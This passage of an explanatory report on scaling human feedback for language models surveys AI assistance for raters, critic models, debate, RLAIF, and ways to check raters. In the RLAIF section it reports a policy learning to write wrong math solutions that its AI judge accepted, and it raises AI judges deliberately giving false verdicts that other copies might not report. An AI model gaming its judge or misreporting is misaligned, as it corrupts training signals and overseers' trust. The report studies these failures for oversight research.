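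| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure is an estimate from the other two in its row. Raters who saw the verdicts did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Evidence alone was the only form of help that raised accuracy significantly. A quotation can still be useful when the assistant draws the wrong conclusion from it, because the rater can read it and draw a different one. Selecting the quotations seems to have mattered, since raters who saw only the raw search results did about as well as those without help (68.7%).

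Warnings and bonuses didn't stop raters from relying too much on the AI assistant. The interface displayed reminders in several places that the assistant could be mistaken. In a further test, raters could double their pay if at least 80% of their verdicts were right. Those who saw the AI's verdicts still did significantly worse than unassisted raters on cases the AI got wrong.

### Practice can make the help useless

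Jain and colleagues also collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence, so they could take a majority vote. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the easier sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters were unassisted. However, anyone from the earlier experiments could take part, so many of these raters had more practice. In a later round, experienced raters without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, even with fewer votes per sentence. Practice could therefore account for about half of the two-point gain.

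By that later round, the accuracy of unassisted individuals rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and showing the AI's verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy. Practiced raters had probably learned to find good evidence themselves. A team using online human feedback may therefore find that its first-round test of the assistant is out of date a few rounds later, even if neither the assistant nor the policy has changed.

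### Did the gains carry over to other tasks?

A follow-up with one of the same researchers, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found much less benefit. The study collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The items came from eight datasets and included questions about facts and cultures, reasoning problems, emotional conversations, biased answers, lies by language models, and potentially unsafe plans and actions by AI agents.

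Three raters judged each item in each of three conditions. In the first, they worked alone. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet proposed up to three answers with a short reason for each, shown in random order and without the model's confidence levels. The researchers hoped that seeing alternatives would stop raters from just accepting the model's top answer. In the third, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

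| Accuracy of the three raters' combined answer | Several proposed answers (Sonnet) | Divided task (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Items the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Items the model got right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

In both cases, raters with help corrected far fewer of the model's errors. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but one of its alternatives was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the lie-detection items and 16% on the emotional conversations. Choosing from the list at random would have been more accurate. In the cultural knowledge tasks that were divided into smaller questions, Gemini answered 96% of those questions, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

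These averages combine very different results across tasks. Both forms of help raised accuracy on the bias questions by more than 30 points, but the proposed answers lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions. Neither assistant could search the web. On detailed plans that were unsafe, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the proposed answers and to 84.9% with the divided task. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison is observational, so something other than the help may explain part of these changes.

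Dividing items between people and AI didn't work well either. Unassisted raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, so always choosing the right source would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and raters, even the best selection rule for each combination, picked after seeing the results, scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

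These rules need a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones, and the available scores did this poorly. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time. Jain and colleagues used an assistant trained for a single task and ran it up to 50 times per sentence to measure its confidence. The follow-up also chose datasets because they are hard for current models, so its items aren't typical of what a policy produces.

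The two studies are compatible. The follow-up didn't test evidence without a verdict, the one form of help that had worked, and both studies found that raters tend to adopt an assistant's answers. Shi and colleagues suggest asking raters for their own judgment before showing them advice, but they haven't tested this.

### Written critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had people at OpenAI look for flaws in short summaries of long passages. Some raters also saw eight critiques from a language model, which they could use or edit. To get gold labels, the researchers asked the writers of some summaries to plant a flaw that was hard to detect.

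Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms to be valid, compared with 73% for raters working alone. Assisted raters were therefore almost as accurate, but they wrote more criticisms and so made more invalid ones. The averages imply about 0.4 invalid criticisms per summary with help and 0.2 without.

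Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but they also wrote better critiques of their own summaries, and the second effect was stronger. If that trend continued, an assistant could keep up with the policy. However, models were better at recognizing a poor summary than at pointing out what was wrong with it, and this gap didn't shrink in larger models. A rater could therefore receive no useful critique of a summary even though the model had some internal sign that it was flawed. The models had learned to critique by imitating people, and Saunders and colleagues didn't know whether the trends would hold under reinforcement learning.

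OpenAI's next version, CriticGPT, used RLHF to train a model related to GPT-4 to find bugs in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) said they built it because even experienced experts would soon be unable to judge models' outputs reliably. To create training examples, raters inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Critiques of the code could then be scored on whether they found that bug.

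CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than raters did, although the raters typically had five years of experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. This test used only bugs that a rater had already caught, so it provides little evidence about the bugs that people overlook.

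The critic also reported nonexistent bugs and flagged trivial issues much more often than people did. When raters edited its critiques, the results covered about as many real problems as the originals and contained fewer nonexistent ones. Raters mostly kept or deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so their main contribution was to filter out false alarms.

Longer critiques contained more real bugs but also more false ones, and the right balance between the two shifts as the policy improves. Once errors become rare, a larger share of the critic's reports will be false alarms, as with raters' own flags, and a rater who has dismissed several in a row may also dismiss a correct report.

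CriticGPT also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless" and had people review the answers it flagged. In 24% of these, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person checked "flawless" answers without a critique, they rated only 6% as similarly poor. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some of its critiques may have persuaded reviewers of problems that weren't there.

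McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on the assisted labels, which would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but noted that a critic could introduce a new, consistent bias into the labels. Such a bias could do more damage than the scattered mistakes it replaced.

### Debate between two models

A critique is hard to use if the rater can't tell whether it is valid. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers and letting a person pick the winner. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that honest arguments would tend to win.

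*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges couldn't. Each question had two possible answers. The debaters argued for three rounds and could support their claims with quotations, which a program checked against the text. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions.

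| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When the researchers made the models more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. An ordinary RLHF policy resembles the consultant, since it presents one answer and earns a reward if the rater accepts it. Debate therefore seemed like a form of help that might get better as the policy improved.

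Much of the benefit may have come from the checked quotations, which gave judges reliable facts from a text they couldn't see. Later experiments removed this advantage. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%.

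The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but the judges started below chance and ended not far above it, at 57.6%. The percentages imply 92 judges in that condition, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points. The final accuracy is therefore compatible with guessing, and its difference from consultancy could also be due to chance. Judges who were highly confident after a debate were right about three-quarters of the time, so a team could get better labels by keeping only those judges' verdicts, but it would have to discard most of the verdicts it collected.

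Results for AI judges were mixed. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall wasn't statistically significant.

Rhetoric can also sway the people judging a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add jargon, logical fallacies, length or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgment. The changes moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong.

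Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had pushed none the other way, so an arbitrary change of style would probably have a smaller effect. But training a policy to win debates selects in a similar way, because it reinforces whatever arguments sway the judge.

Jain and colleagues also tried a simple version of debate, showing raters one report that argued a sentence was accurate and another that argued it was not. This avoided overreliance, but raters were 64.9% accurate, slightly less than raters without help. The two reports together were twice as long as any other form of help, and raters may have ignored them.

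### Why the assistant's errors must be different

Assistance keeps working as the policy improves only if the assistant makes its mistakes on different items from both the rater and the policy. Suppose a policy gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a rater working alone accepts 40 of those wrong answers. An assistant also gets 100 of the 1,000 wrong, and it spots the policy's mistake whenever it knows the right answer. The table ignores false alarms and assumes that a valid objection always convinces the rater.

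| The assistant's errors | Wrong answers it spots | Accepted if the rater also checks | Accepted if the rater copies the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the policy's and the rater's | 90 | 4 | 10 |
| Correlated with the policy's (0.6) | 36 | 26 | 64 |
| Correlated with the policy's (0.6) and covering everything the rater misses | 36 | 40 | 64 |
| Identical to the policy's | 0 | 40 | 100 |

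The assistant is 90% accurate in every row, so its overall accuracy doesn't show whether it will help. In the third row it spots 36 wrong answers, but the rater would have caught all of them anyway. The last column shows that when raters rely too much on an assistant that adds nothing, they miss errors they would have found alone.

The correlation of 0.6 is realistic for two AI models. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between the errors of people and a model. People's judgments therefore add information that a second model's do not. Some of that information is lost when raters see an AI's answer first or secretly ask a chatbot.

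The rater's and the assistant's errors also overlap more as training proceeds, for the same reason that hidden errors accumulate. In the first row, once training has removed every mistake that the rater or the assistant can catch, only the four that both miss remain. A newer assistant may catch some of these, but if it comes from the same model as the policy, it may share the policy's mistakes. A program that checks formal proofs avoids this problem because it tests each step by fixed rules, but few outputs are formal proofs.

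Adding more AI judges doesn't help much if they share their errors. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of the average error of K judges who are each wrong with probability ε and whose errors have a correlation of ρ:

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K.

If the correlation between judges' errors (ρ) is 0.6, the average of three judges has 73% of the variance of one judge, and adding more judges can't reduce it below 60%. In the experiments, the best panel of three judges was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

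### Replacing human labels with AI labels

If the AI judges better than the raters, a developer might leave the raters out. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model supplies the preference labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared policies trained at Google on human labels and on AI labels. People liked the two policies' summaries equally well, and they preferred the RLAIF policy's helpful answers 52% of the time, not significantly different from half. They rated 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers to sensitive requests as harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels.

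The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. A language model can also score every new output during training, so there is no need for a separate reward model that could become outdated as the policy changes. It doesn't get tired over a long session, and in Jain and colleagues' experiment it was more accurate than the raters. These are good reasons to use AI labels for ordinary comparisons that a strong model judges well. Simply mixing in human labels may not add much, since Lee and colleagues found that combining the two was no better than using human labels alone.

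Their evidence is limited, however, because people's preferences decided which policy was better. The comparison would not reveal mistakes that both the AI labels and the human evaluators overlooked. The models were also much weaker than current ones, and their summaries were easier for people to judge than a long research report would be.

AI judges tend to fail where the policy fails, which is the main argument against replacing raters with them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested a model as a judge on pairs of answers in which only one had corrected a planted error. The model chose the corrected answer in 87.7% of cases when it could fix the same error without feedback, but in only 72.2% when it needed feedback. The errors it needed feedback to fix may simply have been harder to notice, but a team relying on the judge would still get less accurate judgments on them.

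*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one automatic judge was confidently wrong according to the gold label. The median verdict of three stronger language models repeated the wrong answer in 82 of them. Some of these gold labels may be wrong, since strong models sometimes agree with each other against a label because the label is faulty. If the labels are right, sending an item to a person only when the AI is unsure would have missed nearly all of these errors.

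A policy can also learn to exploit an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on math problems and used the smaller Flash Lite model to judge whether its solutions were right. The policy soon became better at the task than its judge. Its reward then kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

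The researchers then also trained the policy as a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge's reliability held roughly steady for much longer when it could read the critic's arguments. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level instead of declining, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward.

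This worked only after the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. But the limit also prevented the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. No people acted as judges, so it is unclear whether human raters would benefit in the same way.

Stronger policies may remain harder to supervise even with such methods. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments by Engels and colleagues with four oversight games. For a given difference in ability, the overseer was most likely to succeed in debate, but its chance of success fell in all four games as the other system became stronger.

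Jain and colleagues give two further reasons to keep people involved. Some labels record what people want, and people are right about that by definition, although a model may predict their answers well. A capable AI judge might also deliberately give false verdicts, and other copies of the same model could be poorly suited to reporting them.

A team that trains entirely on AI labels still needs some gold labels to find out when the AI labels have stopped working. Some of those gold labels need to be on outputs that the AI judge accepted with high confidence. Kenton and colleagues could see accuracy falling because their math problems had an answer key, which open-ended tasks don't have.

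## Selecting, rotating and checking raters

Besides using AI assistance to change what raters see, a team can change who rates, how long they work, and how it checks and pays them. These changes help only if they address the cause of the problem, so the team first has to find out whether the raters or the policy's outputs have changed.

### Reading an anchor set

Suppose raters judge a set of pairs in the first round and get 80% right. In the sixth round they judge the same pairs again, mixed with new ones, and get 79% of the old pairs and 62% of the new ones right. Their accuracy on current outputs has fallen by 18 points, but their accuracy on the old pairs has fallen by only 1. So about 1 point of the drop comes from the raters and 17 from the new pairs being harder to judge, and retraining or replacing these raters would recover very little of it.

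Now suppose accuracy had fallen to 65% on the old pairs and 63% on the new ones. Most of the decline would then come from the raters, so the team should look at each person's results. If a few people account for the drop, the team can retrain or replace them. If everyone got worse, the cause is more likely to be new instructions, longer hours or a habit that spread through the group and that new raters might soon pick up.

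When accuracy falls because the new pairs are harder to judge, a small experiment can show why. The team gives some of these pairs to experts, and to ordinary raters who get several times the usual time. If extra time restores accuracy, the raters could find the errors but needed longer to do it. If only the experts do better, the raters lacked knowledge. If the experts also split evenly, the pairs are probably near-ties. If ordinary raters agree with each other but not with the gold labels, they are missing the same errors, and the instructions should name those errors.

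The subtraction in the example is approximate because it assumes that a change in the raters affects old and new pairs equally, and fatigue may harm judgments of difficult pairs more. With 200 judgments of old pairs per round, the measured change also has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the 1-point drop could be as large as 9 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 3,000 judgments per round.

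Anchor sets also become less useful over time. Raters may remember pairs they have seen several times, and pairs from an early policy may be so easy that even an exhausted rater gets them right. A team can reduce both problems by showing each rater only part of the set and adding pairs with gold labels from every new round.

### What rotation can and can't fix

Rotation means regularly replacing some raters or moving them to other work. Tired raters get a rest, and those whose standards have drifted leave before they affect many rounds. If the policy has adapted to one panel's habits, a new panel may notice what the old one overlooked.

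No published experiment seems to compare a rotating panel with a fixed one in online human feedback. The nearest evidence comes from *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT. They divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose labels were used in training and 69.6% of the choices of the held-out raters, so the habits of particular raters made only a small difference.

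This result suggests that rotating raters would correct little, but it can't rule out mistakes that all the raters shared. They came from one selected pool, so they may have had the same blind spots. Suppose a panel misses 60 of 100 errors, 40 because any rater would miss them and 20 because of its own habits. A second panel with different habits can find those 20, but rotating through ten more panels won't uncover the other 40.

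Rotation can also lower accuracy, because newcomers have had less practice. Experience raised unassisted raters' accuracy by almost 8 points in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, so a team that replaces a quarter of its experienced raters might lose about 2 points until the newcomers catch up. It also makes the anchor set harder to interpret, because a change in the verdicts may come from the new raters instead of drift. A team can limit both problems by keeping a core of raters throughout and having newcomers judge the anchor set before they start.

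Breaks are a milder remedy. European Union rules say that airport staff should not normally inspect X-ray images of baggage for more than 20 minutes at a stretch. In *And Now for Something Completely Different* (2015), Dai and colleagues found that short diversions such as comics kept crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks, working longer but did not change the quality of their work. Lasecki and colleagues found in *The Effects of Sequence and Delay on Crowd Work* (2015) that switching between different tasks slowed people down. None of this shows that breaks make verdicts more accurate. The low-prevalence effect doesn't depend on fatigue, so rest alone is unlikely to remove it.

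A team could go further and assign each output to whoever is in the best state to judge it. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) ranked raters by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue, which led to fewer labeling errors than a ranking that ignored mood and fatigue. But the raters were simulated, and the simulation assumed that tired raters perform slightly worse, so the experiment can't show how much real teams would gain.

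### How many checks it takes to judge a rater

Replacing the right people requires knowing who is careless. The usual method is to have an expert judge some of a rater's pairs again and count how often the two agree. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out how many pairs this takes. In their model, a rater judges a share η of the pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. The chance of agreeing with the expert is

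(1 + cη)/2,

where c is four times the product of two margins: how far above 50% a careful rater's chance of picking the better output is, and how far above 50% the expert's is. When the outputs are close in quality, both margins are small and c is tiny, so careful and careless raters agree with the expert about equally often.

The researchers propose showing raters some pairs twice and counting how often they repeat their choice. The same formula applies, but c now depends on how consistent a careful rater is. The table gives the formula's estimates of how many pairs a team needs to distinguish a rater who is always careful from one who guesses 20% of the time, with a 5% risk of mistaking either for the other.

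| Check | Agreement, careful rater | Agreement, rater who guesses on 20% | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's label, reward gap of 2 | 79% | 73% | 580 |
| Expert's label, reward gap of 1 | 61% | 59% | 5,700 |
| Repeated pair, careful raters repeat 99% of choices | 99% | 89% | 50 |
| Repeated pair, careful raters repeat 68% of choices | 68% | 64% | 1,900 |

Checking raters against an expert is expensive, even in the best case. On three public datasets where most preferences were unclear, Liu and colleagues calculated that an expert would have to check 100 to 500 pairs per rater, even if the expert knew exactly what share of people preferred each output. A fourth dataset with clearer preferences required far fewer. For a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert might have to check several hundred every week, in which case the company might as well pay experts to do the labeling.

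Repeated pairs look much cheaper only if careful raters nearly always make the same choice again. The 99% in the table is the value the researchers used to simulate different ways of paying raters. The 68% comes from the memory study described earlier, where people seemed least consistent when their first preference was slight. The advantage of repeated pairs may therefore shrink as the policy improves and more pairs become close.

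A rater can be consistent without being accurate. Swapping the order of the two outputs catches a rater who always picks the left one, but not one who always picks the longer one.

### Known-answer questions

A team can check raters by hiding known-answer questions, also called golden questions, among the ordinary ones. These are pairs for which the team already knows the better output, and it needs fewer of them if the answers are clear. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these questions should have nearly certain answers and look just like the rest. A wrong choice on a debatable question doesn't prove that the rater was careless, and raters who can spot the golden questions can be careful with those and guess on everything else. The paper recommends using a few dozen to a hundred questions, because raters can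 learn to recognize a small set.

To reduce the work of finding candidates, the researchers used a reward model to select the pairs with the highest-confidence predictions. On most of the six preference datasets, the model's prediction matched the existing label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs with the highest confidence. Experts can then remove any doubtful pairs.

The researchers tested this with 90 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for research participants. Each person chose the safer of two responses for nine requests, two of which were checks. For the checks, half of the participants got realistic questions with known answers. The other half got the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response. Everyone received a fixed payment and could earn a 50% bonus by passing both checks.

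| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, raters who passed | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, raters who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic known-answer question | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Question with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The realistic questions separated the better raters from the worse ones by 11 points, compared with 7 for the instructions. With 45 people in each group and only seven ordinary pairs per person, the difference between these gaps could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also chosen unusually clear ordinary pairs so that they could measure accuracy. The test therefore shows that such questions can identify inattentive raters, but not that they can identify raters who judge close pairs well.

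### Paying for the results of checks

Checks can also encourage raters to be careful if their pay depends on the results. *How Humans Help LLMs* mathematically compares a bonus scheme, which gives raters an extra payment if they pass enough checks, with proportional pay, which gives them a little more for every check they pass. The paper measures both schemes against an ideal case in which the company can see exactly how careful each rater is.

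Both schemes get closer to this benchmark as the number of checks, n, increases. The shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for proportional pay, so going from 25 checks to 100 would cut it by about 58% with the bonus and 75% with proportional pay. The bonus does worse because more checks make the result more predictable, so a rater can safely relax until they are just above the passing mark. Proportional pay has no passing mark, so even a little extra care always earns more.

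According to the paper on golden questions, the bonus still has an advantage because it gives the company clearer control over how careful raters must be. In practice, the choice may matter less than the quality of the checks. Both results assume that raters weigh pay against effort fairly precisely. The experiment on Prolific offered everyone a bonus, so it doesn't show whether the bonus improved anyone's work.

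### Why the questions have to get harder

As the policy improves, it becomes harder to keep known-answer questions realistic while being certain of their answers. Pairs with an obvious answer become rare among ordinary pairs, so they start to stand out. Testing raters only on pairs with a wide gap in quality also shows whether they are paying attention, but not whether they can judge the policy's current outputs.

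Using a reward model to choose the questions can also penalize good raters. If the model has learned to favor confident answers, it may score the confident answer in a pair much higher even when that answer is wrong. A rater who notices the mistake would then fail the check, and over several rounds the team could dismiss the people it needs most. Gold labels for these questions should therefore come from a source that doesn't depend on the raters' earlier preferences.

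### Planted errors

By planting an error in a good output, a team can create a question that is hard for raters but has a known answer. The rest of the output comes from the current policy, so the question looks like ordinary work. CriticGPT's developers used this method for code. A human-feedback team could adapt it by keeping only the planted errors that some experienced raters miss, and replacing them as raters improve.

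By planting errors, a team can estimate the share of errors raters catch without an expensive search for real ones. Suppose a team plants errors in 50 of 1,000 outputs. Raters find 30 of them, a catch rate of 60% with a margin of error of about 14 points, and also find 12 real errors. If real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones, the outputs contained about 20, and the raters missed 8. But the real errors have survived several rounds of training, so they may be harder to notice. If raters catch only 30% of them, there were about 40, and the raters missed 28. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones, which the team can check by gold-labeling a random sample of outputs.

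The planted errors also raise the prevalence of errors, which might make raters less reluctant to flag them. Airport security uses a similar method, threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. In the example above, planting raises prevalence by 5 points, far less than the difference between conditions in most of the low-prevalence experiments, so the effect on raters' attention may be small. Raising it much further would take up more of the raters' time and might lead them to flag sound outputs. The team has to remove the damaged outputs before training, or the policy could learn from errors the raters missed.

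### Raters who secretly use chatbots

A rater who copies a chatbot's verdicts may pass many of these checks. Some raters do use chatbots. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed three contractors working on OpenAI's models, and two said people had lost their jobs for it. One said it happened "all the time". The projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, but Cox doesn't estimate how many use AI.

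Other estimates range from under 1% to about 40%, partly because they measure different things. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers use language models to produce text, and another study in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. In the paper's own survey, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers had noticed such use at least once, but this doesn't measure what share of workers do it.

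The lowest figure comes from a study that Prolific funded. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from twelve companies as probably not written by a person, and around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The study used participants with high approval ratings and a detection tool that outside researchers can't test. The flagged responses were so poor that they probably came from older automated scripts, not chatbots. None of these figures measures how often people use a chatbot to choose between two outputs.

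AI use is especially hard to detect in preference labels because a label is just a click. Researchers who suspect that a worker used AI to write an answer mostly look at its style and how quickly the worker finished. A click leaves no text to analyze, though contractors on OpenAI's projects also write critiques. Cox quotes instructions that forbid reviewers to use AI detection tools because "they are not reliable" and tell them to judge the overall pattern instead. Speed is also a weak signal because experienced raters are fast too.

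*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for scoring raters that works with clicks. It first gets a chatbot's verdict on each pair the raters judged. Then, among pairs that got the same chatbot verdict, it measures how often a rater matches another rater on the same pair and subtracts how often the two match on different pairs. The difference is the rater's score.

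Suppose the chatbot prefers output A on 100 pairs, and people who judge carefully prefer A on 70 of them and B on the other 30. If two careful raters always agree, their answers match 100% of the time on the same pair and 58% of the time on different pairs matched at random. Their score is the difference, 0.42. A rater who copies the chatbot always answers A, which matches a careful rater's answer 70% of the time whether the pairs are the same or different, so the copier scores 0. A rater who guesses also scores 0.

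Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of subjective judgments with simulated cheaters, and it was more robust than the alternatives they tried. It works best when the team's chatbot resembles the one the raters use, and it can miss raters who form their own opinion and then mix it with the chatbot's. The scores should become less useful as the policy improves, because even careful raters agree only slightly more often than chance on close pairs.

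If raters copy labels from a chatbot and nobody notices, human feedback can end up resembling AI feedback. Suppose 30% of raters copy the same chatbot and the team takes the majority of three labels. In about 22% of pairs, at least two of the three raters are copying, so the chatbot's answer becomes the majority label. A weaker form of this effect occurs when raters are openly shown an AI's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labeled texts with and without a language model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels toward the model's. The model then scored much higher when tested against those labels than against unassisted ones.

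Some raters deliberately choose bad outputs. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random or purposely picked the worst output. Purposely picking the worse output does twice as much harm as guessing. If careful raters pick the better output 88% of the time, having 10% of raters guess lowers the overall rate to 84%, while having 10% choose the output they think is worse lowers it to 80%. Known-answer questions should expose a rater who does this consistently, because that rater would get nearly all of them wrong.

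### Where to spend raters' time

A team that already has attentive raters can cheaply improve their judgments by changing the question. Henkel and Hills (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets Combining Crowdworkers and Comparative Judgement*, had about 40 crowdworkers judge students' answers to reading questions. Crowdworkers were 73% accurate when marking single answers as right or wrong, and 86% accurate when choosing the better of a right and a wrong answer. The researchers say agreement rose more than it had in earlier work that used screening, training or bonus payments.

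Part of this gain is automatic. In signal detection theory, an unbiased rater who judges 73% of single answers correctly should judge about 81% of such pairs correctly, because the rater has two answers in which to notice a difference. Comparisons also don't show when both answers are wrong, so a team that needs to know this still has to run pass/fail checks.

For harder outputs, the team can collect more labels, allow more time or hire experts. The best choice depends on the output, as an invented example shows. One ordinary label costs $2. Five labels from different raters cost $10, as does one label from a rater who takes five times as long. An expert's label costs $40. Each cell in the table shows the accuracy and, in brackets, the extra cost per additional correct label.

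| Type of pair | One ordinary label | Majority of five | Five times as long | One expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close in quality | 56% | 61% ($156) | 57% ($800) | 58% ($1,900) |
| Long, with one buried error | 60% | 68% ($97) | 95% ($23) | 70% ($380) |
| Specialized subject | 54% | 57% ($231) | 56% ($400) | 90% ($106) |

The cost of an additional correct label is a better guide than the average cost of a correct label, because a coin flip is right half the time and costs almost nothing, so it would have the lowest average cost. In this example, the cheapest way to improve accuracy is extra labels for close pairs, extra time for long outputs, and experts for specialized pairs. If 100 of 1,000 pairs are specialized, sending only those to experts costs $5,800 in total, compared with $40,000 for sending all 1,000.

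The majority figures assume that raters make independent errors, so they don't apply where raters share a bias. Even $156 may be too much to pay for a correct label on a close pair, because choosing the slightly worse output does little harm. For training a reward model, labeling five close pairs once each may help more than labeling one pair five times. Repeated labels are more useful for evaluating a policy or for finding out whether a near-tie comes from strong, opposing preferences.

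The team also has to recognize which outputs need which treatment. Length and subject are easy to see in advance, and a small difference between the reward model's scores suggests a close pair. But the reward model may score the worse output much higher, and an ordinary-looking answer may contain a mistake that takes expertise to spot. Some of the extra time and expert labels should therefore go to randomly chosen outputs, including short ones whose scores differ widely.
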